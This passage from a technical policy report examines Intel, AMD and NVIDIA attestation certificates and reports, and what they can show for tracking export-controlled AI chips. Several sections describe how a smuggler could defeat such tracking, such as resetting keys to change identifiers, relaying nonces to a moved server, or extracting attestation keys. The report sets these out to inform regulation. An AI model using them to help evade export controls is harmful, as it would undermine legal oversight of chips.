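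| SGX Type | 0, 1 or 2 | Standard, scalable, or scalable with integrity protection for memory |
| Platform Instance ID | 16 bytes, multi-socket only | Identifies one assembled set of processors with shared keys |
| Dynamic Platform | True or false, multi-socket only | Whether the owner can add processors later |
| Cached Keys | True or false, multi-socket only | Whether Intel stores the machine's root keys |
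| SMT Enabled | True or false, multi-socket only | Whether each core can run several threads at once |

A PPID identifies the processor in a single-socket server, but in a multi-socket server it identifies the whole platform, so its processors share one PPID. A customs officer who counted PPIDs could therefore underestimate the number of processors in a shipment.

The FMSPC is Intel's nearest equivalent to a model name. A verifier uses this code to find the security data Intel publishes for that kind of processor, then compares the security versions with that data. The code also covers custom versions of a processor, so if Intel made a version for just one company, the code might indicate who first bought it. Nothing else in either maker's certificate comes closer to describing a customer, but the code is little help in identifying the present owner, because the company can resell its custom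 processors.

The sixteen component versions have no names in the certificate. Fortanix's code shows that Intel labels some of them in separate security data, for example as "Early Microcode Update". In Fortanix's samples, the CPUSVN is a single field containing the same sixteen numbers.

Like an AMD processor, an Intel processor can have several certificates. Two in Fortanix's test data have the same PPID but different first component versions, 13 and 14. Intel lets a customer request certificates for all of a machine's security levels at once, so having the newest certificate doesn't show that the machine has the newest firmware.

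### A decoded Intel certificate

Fortanix's code also includes a complete certificate in encoded form. Decoded, it contains the following.

| Field | Value | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 20 bytes, beginning 82 BB EE | Belongs to this certificate alone |
| Issuer | Intel SGX PCK Platform CA | A multi-socket platform |
| Validity | 16 December 2022 to 16 December 2029 | Seven years |
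| Subject | Intel SGX PCK Certificate, Santa Clara | Intel's standard text |
| PPID | F062F7E9317FB3BE 2FC39982E8E264EB | This platform |
| Component SVNs | 4, 4, 3, 3, 255, 255, then ten zeros | To compare with Intel's published data |
| CPUSVN | 04040303FFFF, then ten zero bytes | The same sixteen numbers |
| PCESVN | 11 | Security version of the enclave that uses the PCK |
| PCE-ID | 0 | The version of that enclave |
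| FMSPC | 00606A000000 | Points to Intel's security data for this kind of processor |
| SGX Type | 1 | Scalable, without the integrity protection of type 2 |
| Platform Instance ID | 81031D81654AF417 DE8CA24C0F01D3F3 | This set of processors with its current keys |
| Dynamic Platform | True | The owner can add processors |
| Cached Keys | True | Intel stores the platform's root keys |
| SMT Enabled | True | Cores can run several threads at once |

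Unlike AMD's serial number of zero, this certificate's serial number lets Intel revoke it without affecting any other certificate. The certificate also contains the address of the relevant revocation list.

The certificate doesn't show how many processors the machine has or which ones they are. An inspector who removed a processor and tested it elsewhere couldn't match it to any field in the certificate, and would need Intel's help to link it to the machine.

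A certificate for a single-socket machine has fewer fields. Another of Fortanix's samples, which contains only the certificate's SGX extension (the block that holds Intel's own fields), has an SGX Type of 0 and lacks the Platform Instance ID and the three true-or-false settings. It has all the other fields, including a PPID that belongs to one processor.

### Intel's registration of multi-socket servers

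A processor in a single-socket server gets its keys from its own hardware, so Intel can issue a certificate without earlier contact with the machine. Processors in a multi-socket server need shared keys, which they create only after the server is assembled. Intel can't know these keys in advance, so the server has to be registered. According to Intel's *Attestation Services*, the company provides this registration service for servers based on its Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors.

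Intel describes a process with five main steps.

1. When the assembled server first starts, the processors' microcode generates random platform keys. Each processor encrypts a copy with its own hardware key, and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, stores the copies.

2. The microcode produces a platform manifest. This contains information about every processor in the machine, the platform keys in a form that only the registration service can decrypt, and a signature from each processor made with its own registration key.

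3. Software on the server sends the manifest to Intel.

4. Intel compares the signatures with a database of the certificates it has issued for the processors' registration keys. It rejects the manifest if any processor is unknown or revoked, or if the processors don't belong together technically.

5. If everything passes, Intel records the platform, returns its PPID and can issue PCK certificates for it.

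Intel already runs a service that a chip-tracking scheme would need, which receives proof from each processor that it is part of a particular machine. The proof is stronger than an entry an operator types into a form, because every processor has to sign the manifest. But the registration request contains only the manifest, with no field for an owner, a buyer or a site, and Intel doesn't require an account to send it. Adding a processor later does require a subscription key, so Intel may then have some idea who the customer is.

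The record is also incomplete, because not every change to a server involves Intel.

| Event | What happens to the platform keys | Does Intel's service take part? |
|---|---|---|
| First start after assembly | The processors generate new ones | Yes, before it can issue certificates |
| Ordinary restart | They stay the same | No |
| Moving processors between sockets | They stay the same | No |
| Removing a processor | They stay the same | No |
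| Adding or replacing a processor | The new processor receives the existing ones | Yes, it must approve the processor |
| Microcode update with a higher security version | The microcode adds a key for the new version | Yes, before it can issue certificates for that version |
| Factory reset of SGX | The processors discard the old ones and generate new ones | Yes, before it can issue new certificates |

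If an owner removes one processor from a two-processor server, Intel's service receives no message, and its record may still show both. If a new owner put the removed processor in another machine and registered that machine, Intel could see that the same processor had signed two manifests, but it might not know where the processor had been in between. Selling the whole server or shipping it abroad doesn't trigger a message either, since the server restarts as usual at its destination.

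The factory reset is a problem for anyone who wants to use the PPID as a permanent identifier. Intel provides a BIOS setting that deletes the stored keys, and suggests using it when a company recycles a server. The next start creates a new platform instance with a new Platform Instance ID. The PPID on such machines identifies the platform instance, so it should change too. An owner could therefore make a machine's PPID stop matching the one in an export record without replacing any hardware.

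But the reset doesn't change the processors' own hardware keys. When the owner registers the server again, the same processors sign the new manifest, so Intel has the information to link the old PPID to the new one. A registry outside Intel would have only an unfamiliar PPID, unless Intel agreed to supply the link. AMD's hwID avoids this problem because it identifies the processor, whatever machine it is in.

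Intel also offers a form of registration in which it keeps less information, where the operator sends the manifest with a certificate request instead of registering the platform first. Intel uses the platform's root keys to work out the certificate's public key and then discards the root keys, so the Cached Keys field is false. Intel still keeps what it calls "standard platform metadata", and a regulator would have to ask the company whether this includes the list of processors.

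The larger limitation is that owners have to register a server only if they want remote attestation. Intel notes that SGX still works on a machine that fails registration, but the machine cannot prove its state to others. An owner who has no use for confidential computing never has to contact the service. Intel's database is therefore likely to be most complete for cloud providers that sell attestation to their customers. A smuggler would have little reason to register a server unless the buyer wanted attestation, or a law required registration for something else the buyer needed, such as security updates or repairs.

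## Reading the certificates and signed reports of NVIDIA GPUs

The Chip Security Act is mainly about GPUs, and NVIDIA's GPU certificates and reports are harder to interpret than those of the processors used alongside them. AMD and Intel publish field-by-field specifications for their device certificates. NVIDIA publishes a full list of the claims in a verifier's result, but much less about the certificates and reports behind those claims. Outside researchers have filled some of the gaps. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) captured the certificates and attestation reports of an H100, a Hopper-generation NVIDIA GPU, in a server with AMD processors. They did this by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's driver and verification software.

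### The five certificates on a Hopper GPU

Three of the five certificates in the chain are for NVIDIA's own signing keys. The other two belong to one GPU.

| Certificate | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's root key, which signs its own certificate | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | Anchors the chain |
| Model | NVIDIA's root key | Driver | Judging by its name, covers one GPU model |
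| Provisioner | The key in the model certificate | Driver | Covers the key that certifies individual GPUs |
| Device identity | NVIDIA's provisioner key | GPU | Identifies one genuine NVIDIA GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU's own device identity key | GPU | Covers the key that signs attestation reports |

NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. Nobody can change the key afterwards, so the device identity certificate would suit a registry that needs a permanent link to the chip. The certificate should also let NVIDIA revoke a single GPU, which AMD can't do with its processors.

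An NVIDIA GPU signs its own attestation certificate, so it can certify a new attestation key without contacting NVIDIA. AMD's service, by contrast, has to issue a new certificate for every combination of firmware versions. NVIDIA's approach is convenient for data centres, but it leaves NVIDIA with no issuing step at which it might notice that a missing GPU is still in use. NVIDIA could notice only if someone checked the GPU and the verifier queried NVIDIA's online service about the certificates.

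### How the attestation key depends on the firmware

Gu and colleagues describe roughly this sequence when a GPU starts in confidential-computing mode:

1. Boot code that nobody can alter starts running on the GPU's control processor.
2. The GPU loads the first piece of replaceable firmware and checks NVIDIA's signature on it.
3. The GPU combines the secret in its fuses with measurements of particular firmware, and derives the attestation key pair from the result.
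4. The device identity key signs a certificate for the new public key.
5. The private attestation key signs the GPU's reports.

Different firmware at the third step produces a different attestation key. An operator who installed an old version with a known flaw would get a new attestation key and certificate, both still linked to the same device identity. A registry that stored the attestation key could therefore lose track of a GPU after an update, which is the same problem that arises from storing AMD's versioned public keys.

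The verifier also checks that the firmware hash in the certificate, called the FWID (firmware identifier), matches the one in the report. This check appears in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything a verifier's result can contain. At least one certificate in the chain must therefore contain a firmware hash, most likely the attestation certificate, since the GPU creates it after measuring the firmware. The check stops an operator from pairing a certificate made under good firmware with a report made under different firmware.

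It is less clear what the GPU measures to derive the key. In the 2025 version of their study, Gu and colleagues wrote that it measures hardware security fuses, which NVIDIA sets at manufacture, and did not mention firmware at this step. Both accounts could be right, since NVIDIA documents a single hash for its ConnectX-8 network card that covers both the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware. The researchers also couldn't establish which of the GPU's internal processors produces the report, because NVIDIA's patents and a talk by its engineers name different ones.

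### What NVIDIA publishes about the certificate fields

NVIDIA does not appear to publish a list of the fields in its GPU certificates, or a printed sample chain from an H100 or Blackwell GPU. Gu and colleagues list the lack of public specifications first among the obstacles to their work. The account below is pieced together from their study and NVIDIA's claims.

| Field | What is public |
|---|---|
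| Subject and issuer | The role of each certificate, but not the exact text |
| Serial number | No published format or example |
| Public key | The device identity key or the attestation key, depending on the certificate |
| Expiry | 31 December 9999 in a Blackwell sample |
| Extensions | A firmware hash in at least one certificate; no published list of others |
| Owner, buyer or site | No sign of any such field |

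The last row is less certain than its equivalent for AMD or Intel, whose specifications show every field. For NVIDIA, we infer the absence of an owner field from the verifier's output and from how NVIDIA issues the certificates. NVIDIA signs the device identity certificate before it sells the GPU, so the certificate could at most name a first buyer.

NVIDIA is more open about other products. The website of its certificate service, NVIDIA Device Identity Services, offers root certificates for two kinds of network part. For the switch trays that connect GPUs in VR NVL systems, NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* names the signing authorities, such as "VR NVL Switch Tray Platform Identity ICA01", and gives a fingerprint of each certificate. IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api* page also prints a certificate that NVIDIA issued for 15 years to "NVIDIA CoRIM signer CX7 ID 2". Its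 key signs files of expected firmware values for ConnectX-7 network cards. The certificate could easily be mistaken for a device certificate, but it doesn't identify any card.

Anyone with a suitable GPU can fill in the table above. Intel (2026) offers client software for its verification service, Intel Trust Authority, and one version returns each GPU's certificate chain and attestation report. Ordinary certificate tools can then print the certificate fields. A regulator could ask NVIDIA or a licence holder for one chain per product before writing a rule that depends on a particular field.

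### What the attestation report contains

The report consists of 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the GPU's driver and firmware. Each record contains the measurement's type and length, followed by a hash of a firmware component or a setting.

The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the data block to find the right files of expected values. (The VBIOS is the firmware in the GPU's flash memory.) These files label the records with generic numbered names, so an inspector can learn that a record is wrong without learning which component it describes. The record's number has also become harder to get, because the current version of NVIDIA's claims, 3.0, has only an overall success or failure, while the first version could list the records that failed to match.

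Despite their name, NVIDIA's "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. A user in the thread describes modifying the driver, loading it and finding that the GPU still passed attestation. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't directly check the driver program, which in confidential computing runs inside the customer's virtual machine. To detect a modified driver, a verifier has to rely on the processor's attestation of that virtual machine and on the virtual machine's own integrity checks.

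The source code of NVIDIA's verifier shows more of what the data block can hold:

- the number of measurements
- identifiers for the GPU's connections to switch chips
- the chip's name
- a flag for the mode in which the GPU is working, alone or with others
- the version of the block's own layout.

Reports include the chip's name only from the Blackwell generation onwards. When the verifier needs a Hopper chip's name to find the right file, it fills in "GH100" instead of reading the name from the report. When a virtual machine uses several GPUs, the verifier checks the mode flag and fails the whole group if some are set up to work alone and others to work together.

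A GPU's measurements can fail to match the expected values even if no one has tampered with it. NVIDIA explains in an advisory that Hopper GPUs can repair a faulty memory channel, which changes the physical measurements that the verifier checks. Drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate, so the GPU fails the check. The Chip Security Act's reporting rule may cover evidence of tampering. If every failed check counted as evidence, the rule would produce reports about GPUs that had only repaired a memory channel.

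### A decoded Blackwell result

Intel's documentation, dated June 2026, includes a sample result for two NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. By default, Intel's service forwards the GPUs' reports to NVIDIA's verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, instead of checking the GPUs itself. It then checks the signature on the answer and copies the claims into a result that Intel signs. The result has 30 claims for each GPU. The table groups related claims, and its last column shows where each value comes from.

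| Claim | Value for the first GPU | Plain meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| hwmodel | GB100 | Name of the chip design | Probably the live report |
| oemid | 5703 | Registered number of the firmware's manufacturer, NVIDIA | Not documented |
| ueid | 48 digits, beginning 837261 | The chip identifier | Not documented, possibly a certificate |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | Version of the GPU driver | Live report |
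| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | Version of the firmware in flash memory | Live report |
| secboot | True | Secure boot is on | Verifier; NVIDIA doesn't document the basis |
| dbgstat | Disabled | Debugging access is off | Verifier; NVIDIA doesn't document the basis |
| eat_nonce | 32 bytes, beginning DF D2 0F | The requester's random number | The requester |
| iss | NVIDIA's attestation service | Who issued the claims | Verifier |
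| Device certificate chain: expiry | 31 December 9999, 23:59:59 | No real expiry date | Certificate |
| Device certificate chain: status | Valid, not revoked | The chain passed, and NVIDIA's status service gave a fresh, correctly signed answer | Verifier |
| Firmware identifier match | True | The hash in the certificate matches the report | Verifier, comparing the certificate with the report |
| Report parsed, signature verified, nonce match | All true | The report is readable, genuine and fresh | Verifier |
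| Architecture check | True | The GPU belongs to a supported generation | Verifier |
| Attestation warning | None | NVIDIA has not put the certificate on hold | Verifier |
| Expected driver values: five checks | All true | The verifier found the right file, with a good signature | Verifier |
| Expected VBIOS values: five checks | All true | The same for the VBIOS file | Verifier |
| Certificates for those two files | Valid until 8 December and 17 October 2027 | Cover the keys that signed the files, not the GPU's keys | Those certificates, checked by the verifier |
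| Index conflict check | True | The two files don't both set a value for the same record | Verifier |
| measres | Success | The measurements match the expected values | Verifier |

Only one value in the table, the expiry date in 9999, definitely comes from the GPU's certificates. Most of the others are the verifier's conclusions. A regulator who received this result would therefore rely on NVIDIA's verifier for almost everything in it, and on Intel to have copied the claims correctly.

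The X.509 certificate standard reserves the last second of 9999 for certificates with no well-defined expiry. One of the five NVIDIA certificates reportedly has this date, but it is unclear which one. A stolen NVIDIA key would remain acceptable until NVIDIA revoked it. AMD's and Intel's certificates last about seven years, after which a careful verifier would reject a stolen key.

The certificates for the signed files of expected values expire in late 2027, and the verifier can report their status as "expired". Unless NVIDIA signs those files again, a GPU that still runs this driver and VBIOS in 2028 could fail a check even though it hasn't changed.

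The attestation warning appears when NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold, a form of revocation that the issuer can reverse. Whoever runs NVIDIA's verifier can set it to allow certificates on hold, so two verifiers could give different results for the same GPU.

GB100, in the first row, is the name of a chip design, while the product Intel lists for this generation is the B200. So hwmodel may not distinguish an export-controlled product from another that uses the same design.

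### The chip identifier in NVIDIA's results

The claims for the two GPUs in the sample differ only in ueid, the one a registry would need. Lundblade and colleagues, whose standard defines ueid, describe it as effectively a serial number for the device.

NVIDIA defines the ueid only as "Universal Entity Id" and doesn't document where the number comes from. Both sample values fit in 20 bytes, the length of the serial number in the Intel certificate decoded earlier, so the verifier may take them from a certificate. If it uses the device identity certificate, the identifier is as permanent as the chip's fuses. If it uses the attestation certificate, the identifier might change with the firmware, and an operator could then break the link to an export record by installing an update. Before building a registry on the ueid, a scheme designer should check whether it changes by reading it from one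 GPU before and after a firmware update.

In version 1 of NVIDIA's claims list, a GPU checked through NVIDIA's online service had two identifiers, a ueid and a UUID, while a GPU checked by software on the local machine had only the UUID. Version 3 has only the ueid. A company that has kept inventory records since the early Hopper years may therefore hold identifiers that don't match current results, and it would need to check those GPUs again or find results that contain both identifiers.

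### What the full claims list leaves out

Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's list has six claims about the result as a whole and 31 about each GPU. Of those 31, 21 give the outcome of a check on a signature, a certificate, a file or a measurement. The other ten are as follows:

- three that identify the hardware and its maker (hwmodel, ueid and oemid)
- two firmware or driver versions
- two security settings (secboot and dbgstat)
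- the issuer and the random number
- an optional list of connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs inside a server.

None of the 37 claims identifies an owner, customer, use or place. The six overall claims include a "subject", which in this kind of result is the hardware.

The NVSwitch claim is the only one that describes anything around the GPU, and Intel's sample omits it. The claim identifies each GPU's switch connections, so two GPUs connected to the same switches are presumably in the same machine. If those identifiers stay constant, an inspector could compare this month's results with last month's and see that a GPU had moved to a different server. The inspector would not know where either server was, and a smuggler could move the whole server without changing the claim.

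NVIDIA doesn't always keep the list up to date. According to the list, the architecture check passes only for the Ampere and Hopper generations, but the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample passed it. Anyone who writes a legal requirement around a claim should read its definition and also test it on the actual product.

Intel strongly recommends that customers with serious workloads supply a key for NVIDIA's online service, since NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability without one. NVIDIA may be able to connect that key to a customer account, but the claims in the service's result contain nothing about the account holder, which could be a cloud company, its tenant or a contractor.

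### Network cards and switches

An AI server also contains network parts with their own certificates. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists attestation support in the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3 network processor and the NVLink6 switch chip.

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates, numbered L1 to L6, all of which the card itself supplies.

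| Certificates | Where the card keeps them | When they come into being |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | In the device's firmware image | Before NVIDIA ships the card |
| L4 | In write-protected memory | During manufacture |
| L5 and L6 | In memory that loses its contents without power | Each time the card starts |

In ConnectX-8's certificate chain, L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs next. The L6 key signs the card's measurements. NVIDIA describes the same two hashes for BlueField-3. Both products store them in an extension that the industry's registry reserves for a different kind of data, so general-purpose software might misread them. These certificates are further evidence that NVIDIA puts firmware hashes in its chains, although the GPU's chain is shorter and its details could differ. ConnectX-8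 also has spare slots for a customer's own certificates.

NVIDIA documents the ConnectX-8 card's measurements much better than the GPU's. *ConnectX-8 Measurements* explains every record by number. Version 1.2.0 has 51 records, 32 of them reserved. Instead of hashes, several contain readable values such as firmware versions, security versions and whether anyone has used a debugging token since the last reset. Record 50, which concerns debugging, includes part of an identifier unique to the device. NVIDIA could publish a similar list for the GPU's 64 records without changing any hardware, and inspectors could then tell what a failed measurement was about.

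According to NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates*, each manufacturing facility has its own certificate authorities for individual switch trays. A tray's certificate chain could therefore indicate where NVIDIA or its contractor provisioned it. The provisioner certificate in a GPU's chain may contain a similar clue. Neither clue would show where the part went after it left the factory.

Registering network parts alongside GPUs would make a server harder to disguise, but a smuggler could easily get around this by removing the network card and selling the GPUs without it.

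### AMD's Instinct GPUs

A scheme limited to NVIDIA GPUs would leave out AMD's Instinct data-centre GPUs. Neither AMD's certificate specification for server processors nor Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* covers them. *SPDM Attestation* documents attestation for AMD's Alveo accelerator cards, and it lists commands for requesting a card's measurements but not the standard command for fetching a certificate chain. Before including Instinct GPUs, a scheme designer would need AMD's documentation of their certificate fields, their chip identifier and the modes in which they can sign a report.

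### Whether a GPU has to be in confidential-computing mode

Many GPUs run with confidential computing switched off, so it matters whether they can still attest. Intel requires the mode to be on for the C version of its client, which supports the H100 and H200 (Hopper) and the B100 and B200 (Blackwell). That requirement applies only to this software, so the GPU itself may or may not be able to sign a report with the mode off. For now, a scheme for these four products should assume that operators have to turn it on.

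Confidential-computing mode is also available on chips other than the most powerful ones. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a confidential-computing server with eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition GPUs. Each product would still need to be tested separately, because support for the mode, for attestation and for checking several GPUs together can be added at different times. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, an eight-GPU server could use the mode with only one GPU at a time. Intel's service now accepts up to eight GPUs in one request.

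Turning the mode on has some costs for the operator:

- It takes effect only after the GPU resets, so the operator has to interrupt any running job.
- The GPU needs a processor that can protect a virtual machine, such as one with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX.
- The host machine loses most of its view into the GPU. Gu and colleagues read every control register they could address on an H100. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% with it on.

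The last of these is useful to a cloud customer, but it may interfere with an operator's own monitoring tools and could hinder an inspector who wanted to examine a GPU from the host. With the mode on, the inspector would have to work mainly from the signed report.

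## What a passed check proves, and which fields are misread

A passed check proves that someone holding a key certified by the maker signed this particular request. It also links that key to a chip, its general type and a set of firmware versions. It doesn't show who owns or uses the chip, or where the chip is.

### What follows from a valid chain and a fresh report

Suppose a verifier sends a new random number and receives a signed report that contains it. Every signature is valid up to the maker's root certificate, and the maker hasn't revoked any certificate in the chain. The verifier can then conclude that:

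- someone with the private key signed the report after the verifier generated the random number
- the maker certified the key as belonging to a genuine chip, either directly or through another of the chip's keys
- the key belongs to the chip identifier in the certificate, which on a multi-socket Intel server covers the whole machine
- the chip has the design, or belongs to the product family, named in the certificate or report
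- when the chip last measured its firmware, the firmware was at least as new as the reported versions.

The link to a chip identifier is less certain for NVIDIA GPUs, because NVIDIA doesn't document where the ueid comes from. The token standard by Lundblade and colleagues requires a ueid to be permanent, which would rule out a change after a firmware update. But the standard limits a ueid to 44 characters in this kind of result, and the ueids in Intel's sample have 48 digits. If the sample is accurate, NVIDIA doesn't follow the standard's format, so a scheme designer shouldn't assume it follows the permanence rule.

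Some results may not include an identifier. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, an industry template for data-centre devices, requires only four claims: the random number, the debugging status, the measurements and the name of the template. The ueid and hwmodel are optional, and the template describes its optional claims as "typically non-verifiable". Reports that don't identify the chip could therefore satisfy a regulation that requires devices to "support attestation", so the regulation should list the claims it needs by name.

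A pass also depends on the verifier's policy. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a joint result format for Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its illustrative sample has an overall status of "affirming", the format's term for a pass, but gives the Intel platform's security status as "OutOfDate" and lists two Intel security advisories. The verifier in the sample also found no expected values for two groups of GPU measurements, one of them for the fuses. A regulator who read only the overall status would miss these details.

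The debugging claim is also weaker than it looks. Under the standard, "disabled" means debugging is off now, although someone may have turned it on earlier. The standard has a stronger value, "disabled since boot", but NVIDIA lists only "enabled" and "disabled" as allowed values.

A processor and a GPU could both pass and still be in different machines. Kostal and colleagues include an optional claim that records whether the verifier could prove that all the parts are bound to each other, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". An inspector using a processor's certificate to help identify a GPU server should insist on "true".

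All these conclusions assume the private key is still secret. Researchers have published physical attacks that extract attestation keys from some processors, so a matching identifier shows that the signer has the chip's key, but not necessarily the chip. An owner could in principle extract the key, sell the chip and answer later checks from an ordinary computer until the maker revoked the certificate.

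Using extracted keys to hide missing chips would be hard on a large scale if every chip has its own key, because hiding 1,000 chips would take 1,000 extractions. An inspector could also expose the fraud by finding a chip in one country while its identifier was still in use in another. But the owner has the chip and as much time as they like to extract its key, so a scheme shouldn't rely on the identifier alone when a single chip matters a great deal.

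### Owner, customer, end use and location

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia goes bankrupt and its creditors sell its GPU servers to the subsidiary of a Chinese company. Nobody moves the servers or changes their firmware. The attestation reports from before and after the sale can be identical except for the random numbers and signatures, even though the transfer could be illegal because the new owner's parent company is Chinese.

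Renting out a chip has just as little effect on the report. A cloud company might rent a GPU to a university on Monday and to a front company on Tuesday. If both customers ran a check, they would get the same chip identifier. Kostal and colleagues' format also includes an identifier for the Azure virtual machine. Microsoft could presumably match it to a customer account, but a regulator would need Microsoft's records to do the same.

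A passed check doesn't show the end use because the GPU doesn't measure the customer's work. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its service for expected values lists what a GPU check covers: hardware configuration, firmware, the state of the hardware at startup, settings during operation, the small programs that the driver loads onto the GPU, and some signed NVIDIA data. The customer's program and data aren't on the list. A GPU could run weather forecasts, then weapons design calculations, and pass the same check after each job.

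A chip can also pass the check from the wrong country. If a smuggler takes a server from Singapore to Shenzhen and connects it to the internet, its keys and firmware still work. Even if the inspector sends the request to Singapore, an operator there could forward the random number to a GPU in Shenzhen and return the signed report, and every signature would be valid. Only the delay might reveal the forwarding, if someone measured it.

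NVIDIA may have a clue to a chip's location that isn't in the signed result. According to its privacy notice, it collects IP addresses and the unique identities of GPUs that use the service, and deletes the data when it no longer needs them. An IP address often indicates a country, but it belongs to whichever computer contacted NVIDIA, which could be a verifier in another country or a relay that the operator chose. The logs might help an investigator with a specific suspicion, but they are poor evidence that a chip is where it should be.

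### Chips that don't answer

A regulator might license 1,000 GPUs to a company and receive valid reports from 990 of them. The other ten could be in China, in a repair shop or on a shelf. The reports also don't establish how many GPUs the company has in total, because it could own others that it never registered or connected.

The fault may lie outside the chip. Intel warns that its service returns no result for a joint check if NVIDIA's service is unavailable, and that a long delay can make the random number expire. The C version of Intel's client also returns an error if any GPU in the machine is from an unsupported generation, so one old GPU could prevent seven new ones from reporting.

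NVIDIA's collection of expected-value files can be incomplete too. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, a prospective buyer cites a report that NVIDIA's service had no file for one version of the H200's VBIOS. Without that file, a verifier can't complete the comparison, even for a genuine GPU.

A scheme therefore needs a rule for missing reports. It could, for example, give the operator a week to bring the chip online and then, if there is still no report, send an inspector to find out what happened.

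### Fields that look like the missing facts

Several fields have names or values that resemble the facts a regulator wants. The table includes fields from the makers' certificates, Kostal and colleagues' draft, and the standard for tokens, which are signed messages that hold a set of claims.

| Field or value | What a reader might take it for | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "Santa Clara", United States | The chip's location | AMD's or Intel's own address |
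| Name of an NVIDIA provisioning authority | The chip's location | Possibly the factory that set up the part's keys |
| oemid | The company that built or sold the server | The manufacturer of the GPU or its firmware |
| A certificate's start and end dates | The term of an export licence | The period in which a verifier should accept the certificate |
| exp | The date a licence runs out | The time when the verifier's result expires |
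| intuse | The chip's end use | The intended use of the token |
| ear_nvidia_purpose | The chip's end use | The kind of check the GPU answered |
| tdx_mrowner | The company that owns the processor | An identifier that software sets for the owner of a virtual machine |
| sueids | The chip's owner | Extra chip identifiers that may change when the owner does |
| x_ms_compliance_status | Compliance with export law | Whether a virtual machine meets Microsoft's own requirements |

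A program that sorted AMD and Intel processors by the country in their certificates' address fields would list all of them as being in the United States, including any that smugglers had taken to China. The name of a provisioning authority, such as those in the certificates of NVIDIA's switch trays, can at least point to a real factory.

The "intuse" claim is probably the easiest to misread, because "intended use" sounds like "end use". Lundblade and colleagues put it among the claims that describe the token, separately from those that describe the device. An application can use it to tell apart the tokens it uses for different tasks. In Intel's sample the value is "generic", which would also be correct for a token from a GPU in a weapons laboratory.

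In Kostal and colleagues' draft, NVIDIA's purpose claim prevents someone from reusing a result produced for one kind of check in another. The sample value, "CC-Bounce-Buffer", is named after a method of passing encrypted data between the CPU and the GPU.

The draft's owner field is all zeros in the sample. Even if it had a value, it would apply to the virtual machine, so a cloud customer's software could fill it in without involving the processor's owner. The sueids claim is closer to what a registry needs, since the standard mentions a change of ownership as a reason to replace such an identifier. But a new identifier would show at most that something had changed, and NVIDIA's list doesn't include sueids.

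A single check can involve several dates, which makes them confusing. The device certificates decoded earlier are valid for years, while the verifier's result in Kostal and colleagues' sample is valid for eight hours. None of these dates depends on an export licence. If BIS revoked a licence, the certificate would remain valid unless the maker separately revoked it.

The standard's location claim, by contrast, is meant for the device's position, but neither NVIDIA's list nor the Open Compute Project's template includes it. The template leaves room for five private claims of around 100 bytes each, so a maker whose chip could determine its position could use one to report it and still follow the template.

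Even a correct position might be old. The standard allows a device to store a reading for hours or longer before it signs the token, and doesn't require the token to include the reading's time or age. A server that a smuggler has moved could therefore report its earlier position and still comply with the standard. A regulation that used this claim would also need to require a recent timestamp.

### Whether the model field decides export status

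The standard lets each manufacturer decide how precise the hwmodel claim is, and recipients are supposed to treat it as an opaque code. NVIDIA uses the name of the die, the product's main piece of silicon. A manufacturer can sell one die in several products with different speeds, amounts of memory and connections.

NVIDIA's verifier fills in the same die name, GH100, for every Hopper GPU, including the H100, H200 and H20. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with much less computing power than the H100. If an exporter shipped H100s under papers for H20s, the die name could still match.

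Whether the die name is enough depends on the legal limit. The H200 falls below both of the January 2026 limits for case-by-case review, and the H100 and H20 are no faster, so "GH100" may be enough to apply those limits. But a lower performance limit could fall between the H20 and the H100, and a verifier could not then tell from the die name whether a chip exceeded it.

The VBIOS version provides some of the missing detail. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list the minimum versions for confidential computing with one GPU per virtual machine.

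| Product | Die name | Minimum VBIOS version, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | GH100 | 96.00.D9.00.XX |
| H20 | GH100 | 96.00.D0.00.06 |
| H800 | GH100 | 96.00.5E.00.02 |
| B200 | GB100 | 97.00.C5.00.XX |

The H100 and H200 share a minimum VBIOS version, so the version may not distinguish them. The H20 and H800 have their own minimums, but these are poor identifiers because later updates have different numbers. An example in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* uses version 96.00.5E.00.01, almost the same as the H800's minimum, without naming the product. To identify products by VBIOS version, a regulator would need NVIDIA to provide and update a list of every version for every product.

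The names of NVIDIA's files of expected values are more promising. The driver file's name contains only the die name and the driver version, as in "NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05". A VBIOS file's name has three more codes before the version. In the forum question about the H200, the codes are G520, 0280 and 895 for two different VBIOS versions. In the example on IETF's page and in NVIDIA's guide, they are 1010, 0200 and 882. The codes therefore seem to identify a product or circuit board, and don't change with each update.

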